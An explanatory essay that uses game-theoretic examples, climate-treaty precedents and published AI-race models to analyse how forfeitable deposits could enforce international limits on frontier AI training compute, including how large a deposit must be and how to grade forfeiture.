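# Forfeitable Deposits as Enforcement for Limits on Frontier AI Compute

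## Compute limits between a few parties and the temptation to break them

A compute limit caps the computing power that a state or company may use to develop artificial intelligence. Researchers and campaigners have proposed such limits for the largest AI systems, mostly because they fear that developers will build something nobody can control before anyone knows how to make it safe. Any such proposal needs a way to make the parties comply. One option is a forfeitable deposit, an asset that each party hands over in advance and gets back only if it stays within the limit. Whether a deposit improves compliance depends on how much a party would gain by breaking the limit and on what else discourages it from doing so.

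### What a limit restricts

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. In training, a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers using a very large body of data, which takes thousands of specialised chips for the most capable ("frontier") models. The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. The size of a training run is the total number of operations it takes, while FLOP per second measures the speed of the chips.

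A limit can apply to either quantity. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and found four that give figures. The lowest ceiling is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work towards AI far beyond human ability. The other three, also from 2025, are by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. Three of the four add a lower threshold above which a developer needs a licence or must accept monitoring.

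| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Licence or monitoring above | Ban on computing speeds above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | none |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |

The strict ceilings, 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, differ by a factor of a thousand. In practice, the lower one would stop frontier training, while the higher one would only slow it. Models already in use were trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Their draft would leave existing models in service but forbid new training on that scale. They chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model,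 and they think setting the ceiling too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. A ceiling of 10²⁷ would still allow a run 250 times the size of DeepSeek-R1's.

The speed caps can bind sooner than the limits on total compute. Under Miotti and colleagues' limits, a cluster running at the highest legal speed would take 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years, to reach the total. Under Aguirre's limits, it would take about 116 days.

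For the incentives, the exact form of the limit matters less than its existence. Here, the limit is the most compute a party may use under the agreement, whether inspectors count operations or chips, and a breach is any use above it. Detecting a breach is hard enough to be a subject of its own, but how to respond to one has had less attention. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave open what response would deter a violation. Scher and colleagues list economic sanctions and visa bans, with disruption of the offending project where necessary.

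### Who the parties might be, and where matters stood in late 2026

Scher and colleagues build their agreement around the United States and China, where most frontier development happens. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the two countries made a pact but nobody enforced it elsewhere, it would hold for perhaps a couple of years before another developer caught up. The parties could also be companies, since only a handful work at the frontier.

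In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which meant slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Critics answered that government intervention might mainly protect the firms already in the lead.

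On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is much weaker than a limit. It calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, and Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that it leaves every company free to develop as fast as it likes.

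Governments were talking about AI, but not about compute. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the dialogue at the coming summit in Shenzhen to lead the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to open a direct channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A limit on compute would require considerably more trust than exchanging test methods or reporting incidents.

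### Two parties and one year

Suppose two parties, A and B, have agreed to a compute limit. The figures are invented payoffs in billions of dollars a year, and they include everything a party cares about, security as well as profit.

| | B keeps the limit | B exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets −3, B gets 10 |
| **A exceeds the limit** | A gets 10, B gets −3 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

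Suppose the agreement lasts one year. If B keeps the limit, A gets 6 by keeping it too and 10 by exceeding it. This difference of 4 is the temptation, the extra amount a party gains by exceeding the limit when the other keeps it. If B exceeds the limit, A loses 3 by keeping it and gets 0 by exceeding it. A therefore does better by exceeding the limit whatever B does, and the same is true for B.

A set of choices is a Nash equilibrium when no party can do better by changing only its own choice. In the one-year game's only equilibrium, both parties exceed the limit and get 0, although each would get 6 if both kept to it. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and sceptics of AI agreements usually rely on some version of it.

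Over many years, each party has something to lose by breaking the limit. Let the discount factor, the present value of one unit received a year from now, be 0.9. A party that receives 6 every year forever then holds a stream worth 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 today. Suppose both parties keep the limit as long as everyone has kept it, and exceed it forever once anyone has not. If A breaks the limit, it collects 10 this year and nothing afterwards, which is far less than 60. This rule deters a breach at any discount factor of 0.4 or more, because 6 / (1 − 0.4) = 10.

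The rule works only if A believes the threat. If B threatened to cut off all trade with A forever, and doing so would lose B 20 a year, A might reasonably doubt that B would go through with it. A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such bluffs. It is a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing at any point, including after someone has broken the agreement. The threat to exceed the limit forever is credible because, after a breach, each party expects the other to exceed the limit, and it then does better by exceeding the limit too (0) than by complying (−3).

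### Models in which restraint needs no added penalty

The payoffs in the example include the danger of AI only implicitly. Some recent models include it explicitly, and in several of them self-interest alone can maintain a limit.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from zero (a pause) to one (a full race). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents things like progress in alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. There is no risk while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, the firms face a shared risk of disaster that can grow with the distance from the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

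The outcome depends on a quantity called the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make a race from the safety threshold worth exactly as much as the real race. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and an all-out race is not. Between these two values, both equilibria are possible.

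One of their numerical cases sets g = ½, α = 2 and β = 1, which puts the two cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, and uses an effective hazard of 0.9. Per unit of current profit, their formulas make joint pacing worth 0.40 and a joint race about 0.34, so both firms prefer joint pacing. But if its rival keeps racing, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing. The difference is tiny, but it favors racing, and neither firm can bring about joint pacing alone.

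The same threat as in the two-party example can hold the firms to the slower path. Both pace until one departs, and then both race forever. If the hazard never gets too high, this threat supports permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing. The threat is weaker when rivals see a new model only after a delay, because a firm can then build a lead before anyone responds. At low risk, pacing fails even with a short delay. At intermediate risk, it holds up to some maximum delay, and at high risk it holds however long the delay is.

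This is a serious argument, but the model's assumptions favor restraint. In the model, safety improves on schedule at no cost to the firms, and both firms know how dangerous the race is. Two parties that disagree about the danger could easily fall on opposite sides of a cutoff.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a single decision in which two states, a leader and a laggard, each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of what it has built, which causes a loss of C to both sides. A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage. Pausing becomes rational once C exceeds a threshold, which the paper derives.

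For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with fairly low uncertainty about the technology (0.1 on the model's scale), the model puts the first threshold at about 1.6. This means a state will pause alongside a pausing rival if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. For a state to pause while its rival races, that ratio has to be almost 9. Between the two values, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. Below 1.6, both states race. If one side has a modest lead (0.1 in the model's units), its threshold for joining a pause falls to about 0.4 and the laggard's rises to about 2.8, so the laggard is the one that has to be persuaded.

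It is debatable how far this supports a moratorium. In the model, a "pause" means maximum safety, and one of the two pausing states still eventually wins the contest, so it looks more like a very careful race than a halt. The 15 percent figure is a judgement drawn from expert surveys. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence. The paper concedes that the room for a moratorium looks limited now, but argues that it is growing as governments and the public come to fear the outcome more.

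For an agreement already in force, the thing to ask is how much the first party to break it stands to gain. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study devices built into AI chips that could prove what the chips have been doing. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and the value of defeat or catastrophe at 0, and assume that any detected breach starts an open race. Cooperation is then stable if

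(value of winning) × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (first defector's chance of winning) < 1.

With a value of winning of 1.5 and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the agreement holds as long as the first defector's chance of winning stays below 0.74. Quick detection would keep that chance close to one half, which leaves a decent margin, but the margin depends heavily on the value of winning. At a value of 2 the bound drops to 0.56, and above roughly 2.2 it is below one half, where even instant detection would probably not be enough. Aarne and Petrie estimate that the value would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount, and their formula predicts a breach across most of that range. They chose 1.5 as a compromise between such a state and one with little interest in expansion.

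Gan argues against relying on voluntary restraint. In his model, three companies each decide what share of their compute goes to making AI more capable. Each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and arriving early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. If the companies race, they pass through the critical period of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The common rule that suits them best would extend that period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 percent. If only one company slows to the rule's pace, the chance falls only to 57 percent, a drop 27 percent as large as the rule would achieve. A voluntary pledge on speed would not last, since each company would gain by speeding up again.

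The percentages are illustrative. Gan takes the 75 percent from another group's scenario and fits the strength of the contest so that the companies race at the speed he assumes. His model differs from Fudenberg and Koh's mostly in timing. Their firms can watch each other and react, whereas his companies pick one research share and keep it, so nobody can punish a breach. Gan's companies are in the same situation as A and B in a single year.

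### When retaliation is not enough

With a discount factor of 0.9, A loses 54 in future payoffs by breaching (the 60 less this year's 6), compared with a temptation of 4. A deposit would be unnecessary on those numbers. But the loss is 54 only if the agreement has no last year, it will not collapse for some unrelated reason, and a year of excess compute leaves A with no lasting advantage. All three assumptions are doubtful for frontier AI.

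Suppose both parties know that the limit will last three years. In the third year, neither has any future cooperation to protect, so both exceed the limit. Both expect this whatever they do in the second year, so neither has a reason to comply then either, and the same reasoning applies to the first year. The only subgame perfect equilibrium is for both to exceed the limit from the start. An agreement without a fixed end has a milder form of this problem if the parties expect it to collapse, for instance after a change of government. The threat of retaliation stops deterring them if they think the agreement has less than about a 44 percent chance of surviving each further year, since 0.9 × 0.44 is roughly the critical 0.4.

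A lasting lead does similar damage. Suppose A's year of excess compute puts it far enough ahead that it gets x a year in the open race that follows, instead of the 0 in the original example. A breach is then worth 10 + 9x, which exceeds the 60 from keeping the limit once x is above about 5.6, a little less than A got each year under the agreement. Slow detection matters mainly because a single unnoticed year may be enough to make a breach worthwhile if it creates a lasting lead, whereas without one A would have to exceed the limit unnoticed for nine years.

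Deposits are useful when two conditions hold. First, every party must prefer a limit that everyone keeps to an open race. In Fudenberg and Koh's low-risk case the firms do not, so no deposit would persuade them to sign. Second, the temptation to break the limit must be larger than the present value of what the others can take away by racing in return. This is true in the last year of a fixed term, when A's temptation is still 4 and the others can take away nothing.

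## What a forfeitable deposit is and how it differs from other penalties

A deposit gives A something to lose even in the last year of a fixed term, when B can no longer retaliate. It has four parts:

- an asset that a party hands over in advance;
- a rule of conduct, here the compute limit;
- a test of compliance, which settles who decides whether the party kept the rule and on what evidence;
- a holder, an institution bound to refund the asset if the party passes the test and to withhold it otherwise.

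The adjudicator is the body that applies the test, and forfeiture is the loss of all or part of the deposit after the adjudicator finds a breach.

*Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) analyses a mathematical version of the deposit for games with a known last round. A neutral intermediary holds the players' money and commits to a refund rule before play begins. Only the intermediary has to commit, and the players remain free to break the rule or not to pay in at all. The intermediary never returns more to a player than that player deposited, so the scheme needs no outside money and moves none from one player to another.

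Suppose A and B each deposit 5 at the start of the last year. Assume for now that the adjudicator is certain to find any breach, and ignore a year's interest. If B keeps the limit, A gets 6 by keeping it too and 10 − 5 = 5 by exceeding it. If B exceeds the limit, A gets −3 by keeping it and 0 − 5 = −5 by exceeding it. A now does better by keeping the limit whatever B does, which is the reverse of the result without deposits.

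### Why the payment has to come first

A fine of 5 would produce the same figures only if A paid it. By the time a tribunal sends the bill, A has already exceeded the limit and gained its 10. A will refuse to pay if the other parties' punishment for refusing would hurt it less than losing 5. The fine therefore deters A no more than the punishment for not paying it does, and somebody has to enforce that punishment too. Within a country, a court can solve this problem by taking the money from a company's bank account, but no court can do that to the United States or China.

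Collecting a fine requires cooperation from a party that has just shown it will not cooperate. A party pays its deposit when it joins and still wants the agreement, so after a breach the holder only has to keep it. The adjudicator must still find that a breach occurred, and the holder must resist pressure to return the deposit.

### Kyoto's penalties

The penalties in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that capped the emissions of industrialised countries, relied on the violator's later cooperation. Under UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005), the treaty's Enforcement Branch would deduct 1.3 tonnes from a country's next allowance for every tonne the country emitted above its allowance in the first period, 2008 to 2012. The country would also have to submit a plan for returning to compliance, and it would lose the right to sell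 emission permits until the branch restored that right.

The violator writes the plan, and a ban on selling permits does little harm to a country that is already short of them. That leaves the deduction, which has no effect unless the country accepts a limit for the next period and keeps to it. Suppose a country exceeds its allowance by 100 million tonnes and so owes 130 million. If it ignores the deduction and emits its full original allowance for the second period, it is 130 million tonnes over and owes 169 million. This assumes the same rate throughout, although the rules left later rates to an amendment. If the country continues this way, by the end of the fifth period it owes about 371 million tonnes and has repaid none of them.

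The economist Scott Barrett made this argument in 2003, and the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) summarises it. He added that a country expecting trouble complying could bargain for a larger allowance in the next period, or leave. In the example, 130 million tonnes of extra allowance would cancel the penalty. *A credible compliance enforcement system for the climate regime* (Hovi, Greaker and colleagues, 2012) points out that the penalties were not legally binding and that a country faced no further punishment for failing to carry them out. *Enforcing the Kyoto Protocol* (2007) argues that even if a country did accept the penalties, they would bring it back into compliance only in exceptional circumstances. Hovi, Greaker and colleagues proposed deposits instead.

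Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) reports that by 2005 they were 30 percent above that target and the government had given up on meeting it. Canada later withdrew from the protocol, so it had no second-period allowance from which a penalty could be deducted. *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* reports that Japan and Russia also declined to commit to a second period unless all the main emitters accepted obligations.

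If Canada had paid a deposit at ratification, it would no longer have controlled the money by then, and the treaty could have made withdrawal a ground for forfeiture. But Canada might not have ratified a treaty that required payment up front.

### Other ways to discourage a breach

The examples below use the two-party agreement, with 5 as the sum at stake wherever money changes hands.

| Measure | Example | What has to happen if A exceeds the limit |
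|---|---|---|
| Deposit | A hands 5 to the holder before the year starts | The holder keeps the 5 |
| Fine | A tribunal orders A to pay 5 | A pays |
| Trade sanction | B stops trading with A | B keeps up the sanction at its own expense |
| Retaliation in kind | B exceeds the limit too | B joins the race that the limit was meant to prevent |
| Payment for complying | B promises A 5 for keeping the limit | B does not pay |
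| Sunk cost | A spends 5 on offices for inspectors | Nothing, since A has spent the 5 either way |
| Hardware lock | A's chips cannot run a job above the limit | Nothing, unless A can defeat the lock |

A trade sanction hurts both sides, so the side threatening it may not carry it out. Barrett doubts that trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty would be credible or look legitimate. Trade sanctions can also push the target to manage without the trade. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that American export rules on AI chips, though not a penalty for breaking any agreement, encouraged Chinese developers such as DeepSeek to find ways to do more with less compute.

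Retaliation in kind sometimes works. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The ruling entitled the European Union to impose its own tariffs, and the EU chose politically sensitive goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a battleground state in the 2004 presidential election. The threat was enough to make President Bush lift the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were to start. But the United States had kept its tariffs until late 2003, and Barrett suspects that the long delay before any retaliation made the steel tariffs worth imposing.

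A similar delay in a compute agreement could let a party build a lasting lead. When B does respond, it uses more compute itself, which adds to the danger both parties wanted to avoid. Deposits can be combined with retaliation, as in the equilibria of Salizzoni and colleagues, where a player who deviates loses its deposits and also faces opponents who stop cooperating.

A promised payment of 5 gives A the same incentive as a deposit of 5, since either way A ends the year 5 better off for having complied. But B has to find the money and pay it when the agreement succeeds, whereas a deposit costs the parties only the use of their own money for a year if both comply. B also has a motive to refuse to pay once A has complied, just as a violator has a motive to refuse to pay a fine. Payments do have a political advantage. *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement*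 expects states to see rewards as less of an intrusion on their sovereignty than punishments.

A sunk cost can show good faith, because a party that planned to cheat would be less willing to spend the money. But it does nothing to keep A honest afterwards, because once the inspectors' offices are built, A again chooses between 6 and 10.

### Locks built into the chips

A hardware lock is meant to make the breach impossible. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a second processor sealed into a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. It would monitor everything going in and out, count the operations behind each result, and block any step that would take a training run above a set total.

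The owner could use it to make a "binding commitment", a set of rules that the owner accepts for a fixed time and cannot revoke, and that other parties can verify. A and B could take turns committing a small share of their chips, so that neither would have to commit everything first. Each could also promise to renew well before its commitment expired, so that a missed renewal would warn the other party while the old rules were still in force.

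If such locks worked, they would stop a party that deposits would not deter, either because it did not care about losing money or because winning the race was worth more to it than any deposit it could afford. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they list several unsolved technical problems and expect early versions to compromise on security. Locks would also give whoever sets the rules considerable power over the chips' owners at little expense. A lock restrains only the chips that contain it, whereas a deposit can cover a party's whole stock, including hidden chips, as long as inspectors have some chance of finding out about them.

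The two methods overlap slightly. Petrie and colleagues mention that the enclosure could permanently disable the chip if someone tampered with it. The owner would then lose something valuable for breaking a rule, and the device would serve as both adjudicator and holder.

### From hostages to bottle deposits

Rulers exchanged hostages long before anyone wrote about the theory. Schelling (1980), in a book on strategy that includes his 1956 essay on bargaining, showed that a party can gain by giving a hostage or otherwise making itself vulnerable, because others can then believe its promise. In his starkest example, a kidnapper would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim promises silence, but both know that he will have every reason to talk once he is free. So the victim confesses to a crime of his own, or commits one in front of the kidnapper,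 who can then expose him if he talks.

The hostage has to be valuable enough to the person who gives it, though. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* gives the example of the medieval English knight William Marshal, who as a boy was a hostage for a promise his father John had made to King Stephen. John broke his word anyway, saying that he had the means to make better sons, and Stephen spared the boy.

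In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) applied the idea to contracts between firms. A supplier that builds a specialised plant for one customer will lose most of its investment if the customer cancels. The customer can reassure the supplier by putting up something it would lose by cancelling. Williamson distinguished such commitments, which protect a relationship, from threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage over the other.

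He also saw that whoever receives a hostage may prefer to keep it and invent a pretext. He wrote that a king who loves two daughters equally should send the plainer one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her. Similarly, a good deposit is worth a lot to the party that pays it and very little to anyone with a say in whether it is forfeited.

Another weakness of hostages is that the captor may gain nothing by harming one after the promise is broken, and if he would not do it, the hostage deters nobody. A neutral holder with a fixed rule helps with both problems because it does not profit from a forfeiture and is not allowed to waive one. This protection depends on the holder's own commitment to the rule.

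The idea of refunding the deposit comes from environmental policy. A customer pays a few cents extra for a bottled drink and gets the money back by returning the bottle. Bornstein and Bedi cite a return rate of 95 percent in Michigan a year after its scheme began. According to *Deposit-Refund Systems in Practice and Theory*, similar schemes cover car batteries, tires, motor oil and electronics, and in theory they may control pollution about as efficiently as a tax on the pollution itself.

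Unlike such a tax, bottle deposits don't require anyone to catch people dumping bottles. Anyone who dumps one gets no refund, so the burden of proof falls on the person who wants the money. A compute agreement could likewise refund only parties that prove they kept to the limit. But this would be harder than handing over a bottle, because a party would have to prove that it had not used other chips somewhere. Bottle schemes also have a government that can make every shopper pay the deposit.

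### Borderline cases

If A signs a pledge to pay 5 after a breach, A has agreed in advance to a fine. The pledge is not a deposit, because A still has the money when payment is due.

Frozen assets fail to qualify as a deposit for a different reason. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze a large part of the Russian central bank's reserves. The governments held the assets, but the freeze was a sanction because Russia had never offered them as security and no prior agreement specified what conduct would forfeit them or get them returned. The freeze could work like a deposit from now on if the governments bound themselves to return the money in exchange for specified future conduct, and if Russia believed them.

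An insurer's bond is harder to classify. A pays a premium, and the insurer promises to pay the holder 5 if the adjudicator finds A in breach. The holder is secure as long as the insurer is solvent, but A stands to lose the 5 only if the insurer can recover it from A. The insurer probably can if A is a company with assets that a court can reach. If A is a state that refuses to pay, the insurer bears the loss and A has risked only the premium. The bond therefore deters a state about as well as a deposit only if the state has given the insurer collateral, which then serves as the deposit.

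Suppose A installs some of its chips in B's territory. B could seize them, and because it is A's rival and would benefit from having them, it has a motive to invent a breach, as Williamson warned. Without an independent adjudicator and a rule that binds B to return the chips, they are hostages in the old sense. Chips also make poor hostages because they are worth about as much to B as to A. The locks that Petrie and colleagues describe might help. If the chips needed a licence from A to run, or stopped working when opened, B would gain little by seizing them and A would still lose them.

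### A deposit proposal for AI companies

Some people have discussed escrow for state commitments about AI, but nobody appears to have published a detailed deposit scheme for a compute limit. Bornstein and Bedi come fairly close in a short passage suggesting that a company could pay a governing body an "environmental deposit" before training a model, in proportion to the energy it will use. The company would get part of the deposit back by showing that it had trained the model more efficiently or that the model runs efficiently. They also suggest a safety deposit, which the company would get back with interest after a set period if its model had caused no safety problems.

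Both ideas assume an authority that can make companies pay, so they avoid the main difficulty of an agreement between rival states. The energy deposit rewards efficiency, so a company could earn its refund while training a model of any size. Bornstein and Bedi oppose a general cap on the compute used for development, which they consider harsh and unrealistic. Their main proposal covers only the power that companies use to run models for customers.

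The safety deposit is closer in purpose, but the company forfeits it only after its model has caused harm. If that harm is the loss of control that a compute limit is meant to prevent, taking the company's money will not help anyone. A deposit tied to a compute limit could be forfeited as soon as the adjudicator found that a party had used too much compute, possibly before the training run was finished.

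## How large a deposit must be to deter excess compute

In the last year of the agreement between A and B, retaliation no longer works and the deposit has to deter a breach by itself. Suppose each party has deposited an amount D. Let p be the detection probability, the chance that the adjudicator finds a party in breach if it has exceeded the limit. If B keeps the limit, A gets 6 by keeping it too, and its deposit comes back. If A exceeds the limit, it gets 10 but loses D with probability p, which leaves it with 10 − pD on average. Keeping the limit is better when

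6 > 10 − pD, or pD > 4.

To deter A, the detection probability times the deposit must exceed A's temptation, which is 4. If the adjudicator finds every breach, any deposit above 4 is enough. If the detection probability is 0.5, A has an even chance of keeping both its gain and its deposit, so the deposit must exceed 8, and at a probability of 0.1 it must exceed 40.

If B exceeds the limit, A gets −3 by keeping it and −pD by exceeding it, so A complies when the expected loss, pD, is above 3. If pD is above 4, A does better by keeping the limit whatever B does. If pD is between 3 and 4, A does better by doing the opposite of B. At 3.5, for example, A prefers to exceed the limit if B keeps it (6.5 against 6) and to keep it if B exceeds it (−3 against −3.5). One party may then exceed the limit while the other keeps it, and each would prefer to be the one that exceeds it. *Refundable Deposits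 as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2017) describes a laboratory study of deposits too small to deter.

Delaying the refund slightly raises the deposit required. If the refund arrives a year later and the discount factor is 0.9, it is worth only 0.9D to A today, so the threat of losing it deters A less. The condition becomes 0.9 × p × D > 4. At a detection probability of 0.5, the deposit must exceed about 8.9. If the holder paid about 11 percent interest on refunds, the minimum would return to 8.

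These results assume that the adjudicator never finds a complying party in breach and that A judges a gamble by its average outcome. The deposit needed might be smaller for a cautious government and larger for a reckless one.

Gerber and Wichardt (2007), in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, derived the same condition for any number of players, assuming violations are always detected. In their model, each player decides how much to contribute to something that benefits everyone, such as clean air. Each unit contributed costs the contributor a and benefits it by b. Because b is smaller than a, nobody contributes voluntarily, although all would be better off if everyone did. A player that withholds its agreed contribution c gains (a − b)c, so a deposit above that amount makes contributing its best choice whatever the others do. With a = 10, b = 6 and c = 1, the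 threshold is again 4. This gain is the same whatever the others do, whereas in the two-party example it is 4 or 3 depending on the other party's choice, and the deposit has to cover the larger figure.

### How much of the deposit a breach should cost

A could exceed the limit by a little or a lot, so the agreement has to specify how much of the deposit A forfeits for each size of excess. Suppose the breach in the example is an excess of 100 percent, meaning A uses twice the limit, and that A has enough chips for an excess of 150 percent. Suppose also that the gain rises with the square of the excess, so doubling the excess quadruples the gain. This could happen if only a much larger training run produced a real lead.

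Each party deposits 10, and detection is certain. An all-or-nothing rule takes the whole deposit for any breach. A proportional rule takes 5 for every 100 percent of excess. A stepped rule takes 1 for an excess of up to 25 percent, 5 for an excess between 25 and 100 percent, and 10 for anything larger.

| Excess over the limit | A's gain | Loss, all or nothing | Loss, proportional | Loss, stepped |
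|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.04 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 percent | 1 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 100 percent | 4 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 150 percent | 9 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 |

The all-or-nothing rule makes every available breach unprofitable, and small breaches extremely unprofitable. But suppose A has already gone 10 percent over, perhaps because one of its laboratories miscounted. It has already lost its deposit, so going on to 150 percent would gain it another 8.96 at no further cost. Under the stepped rule, the same move would cost another 9, just enough to deter it.

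Under the proportional rule, A always forfeits more for a larger excess, but in this case the forfeit is too small to deter a large breach. A's loss rises in a straight line while its gain accelerates, and the two are equal at an excess of 125 percent. Beyond that point A gains more than it loses. At 150 percent, for example, it gains 9 and loses 7.5.

Proportional rules can fail for small breaches too. Suppose the first extra compute is the most valuable, say because it lets A finish a nearly complete model, and the gain is 4 times the square root of the excess. A would gain 4 and lose 5 by exceeding the limit by 100 percent, but it would gain 1.6 and lose only 0.8 by exceeding it by 16 percent, so A will exceed the limit slightly.

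In *Can Climate Change Negotiations Succeed?*, Hovi, Skodvin and Aakre (2013) describe a climate treaty under which a country that misses its emissions target loses all or part of its deposit, depending on how far it misses. They argue that the system will deter excess emissions if each country's total deposits exceed its cost of reaching the target. But if a small shortfall forfeits only part of the deposit, the country must also lose more than it saves for a shortfall of any size, and the last few tonnes of a reduction are often the most expensive.

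The stepped rule in the table would also fail in the square-root case, since a party that exceeds the limit by 25 percent gains 2 and loses 1. To design a graded rule, the parties have to know how the gain changes with the size of the breach, whereas for an all-or-nothing rule they need to know only the largest gain.

Small breaches are also harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If each chip averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible rate in training, a facility of that size would take about three days to pass the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, and about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. A low ceiling is harder to enforce with deposits because a facility small enough for satellites to miss can breach it quickly.

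Suppose the probability of detecting a 10 percent excess is only 0.05. In the table's example, A gains 0.04 from the excess. Its expected loss is 0.5 under the all-or-nothing rule, 0.05 under the stepped rule and 0.025 under the proportional rule. The proportional rule therefore no longer deters A, because the expected loss is smaller than the gain.

Marginal deterrence is the effect of penalties on an offender's choice between lesser and greater offenses. Shavell (1989), in *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts*, found that it can justify penalties that rise more steeply with harm, because people who will offend anyway then have a reason to choose the less harmful act. This result requires the chance of being caught to be the same for each act. If the authorities can set their enforcement effort separately for each act, the best penalties are equal, and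 the authorities can deter the worse act by looking harder for it. Inspectors of a compute agreement would fall between these two cases, because they could concentrate on large facilities, but their instruments would partly determine what they found.

*Optimal Marginal Deterrence and Incentives for Precaution* (Lionel 2015) considers offenders who can take costly precautions to keep a basic harm from becoming a worse one, and finds graded penalties worthwhile even when the basic harm is severe. Similarly, a party that has exceeded its compute limit might still choose whether to test its new model carefully, but under an all-or-nothing rule it has no deposit left to lose by being careless. Rasmusen (1995) gives some support for stepped penalties, showing that the best penalty sometimes jumps as harm increases in a model that includes the costs of careful courts and false convictions.

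The evidence on whether graded penalties work comes from criminal justice. *Marginal Deterrence at Work* (Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo, 2017) used data on American prison inmates and state policies over 50 years, and found that steeper penalties went along with less severe crimes. That is encouraging for the theory, but a government deciding on a training run has little in common with an individual criminal.

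A deposit of fixed size has to deter both the first breach and any escalation. If the holder took 5 instead of 1 for a small excess under the stepped rule, that would deter small breaches under both patterns of gain. But the remaining 5 would be less than the 8.96 that a party already 10 percent over could gain by going further. A deposit of 15 could deter both small breaches and this escalation if the holder took 5 for any excess up to 100 percent and all 15 beyond that. A party already in breach could still rise to 100 percent without forfeiting more.

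### What a party stands to gain

The gain from exceeding the compute limit would probably be the most disputed number in a real agreement. For a company, it includes the profit from selling a better model before its rivals can, plus the value of any lasting market advantage this brings, minus the cost of the extra compute. These amounts can differ enormously.

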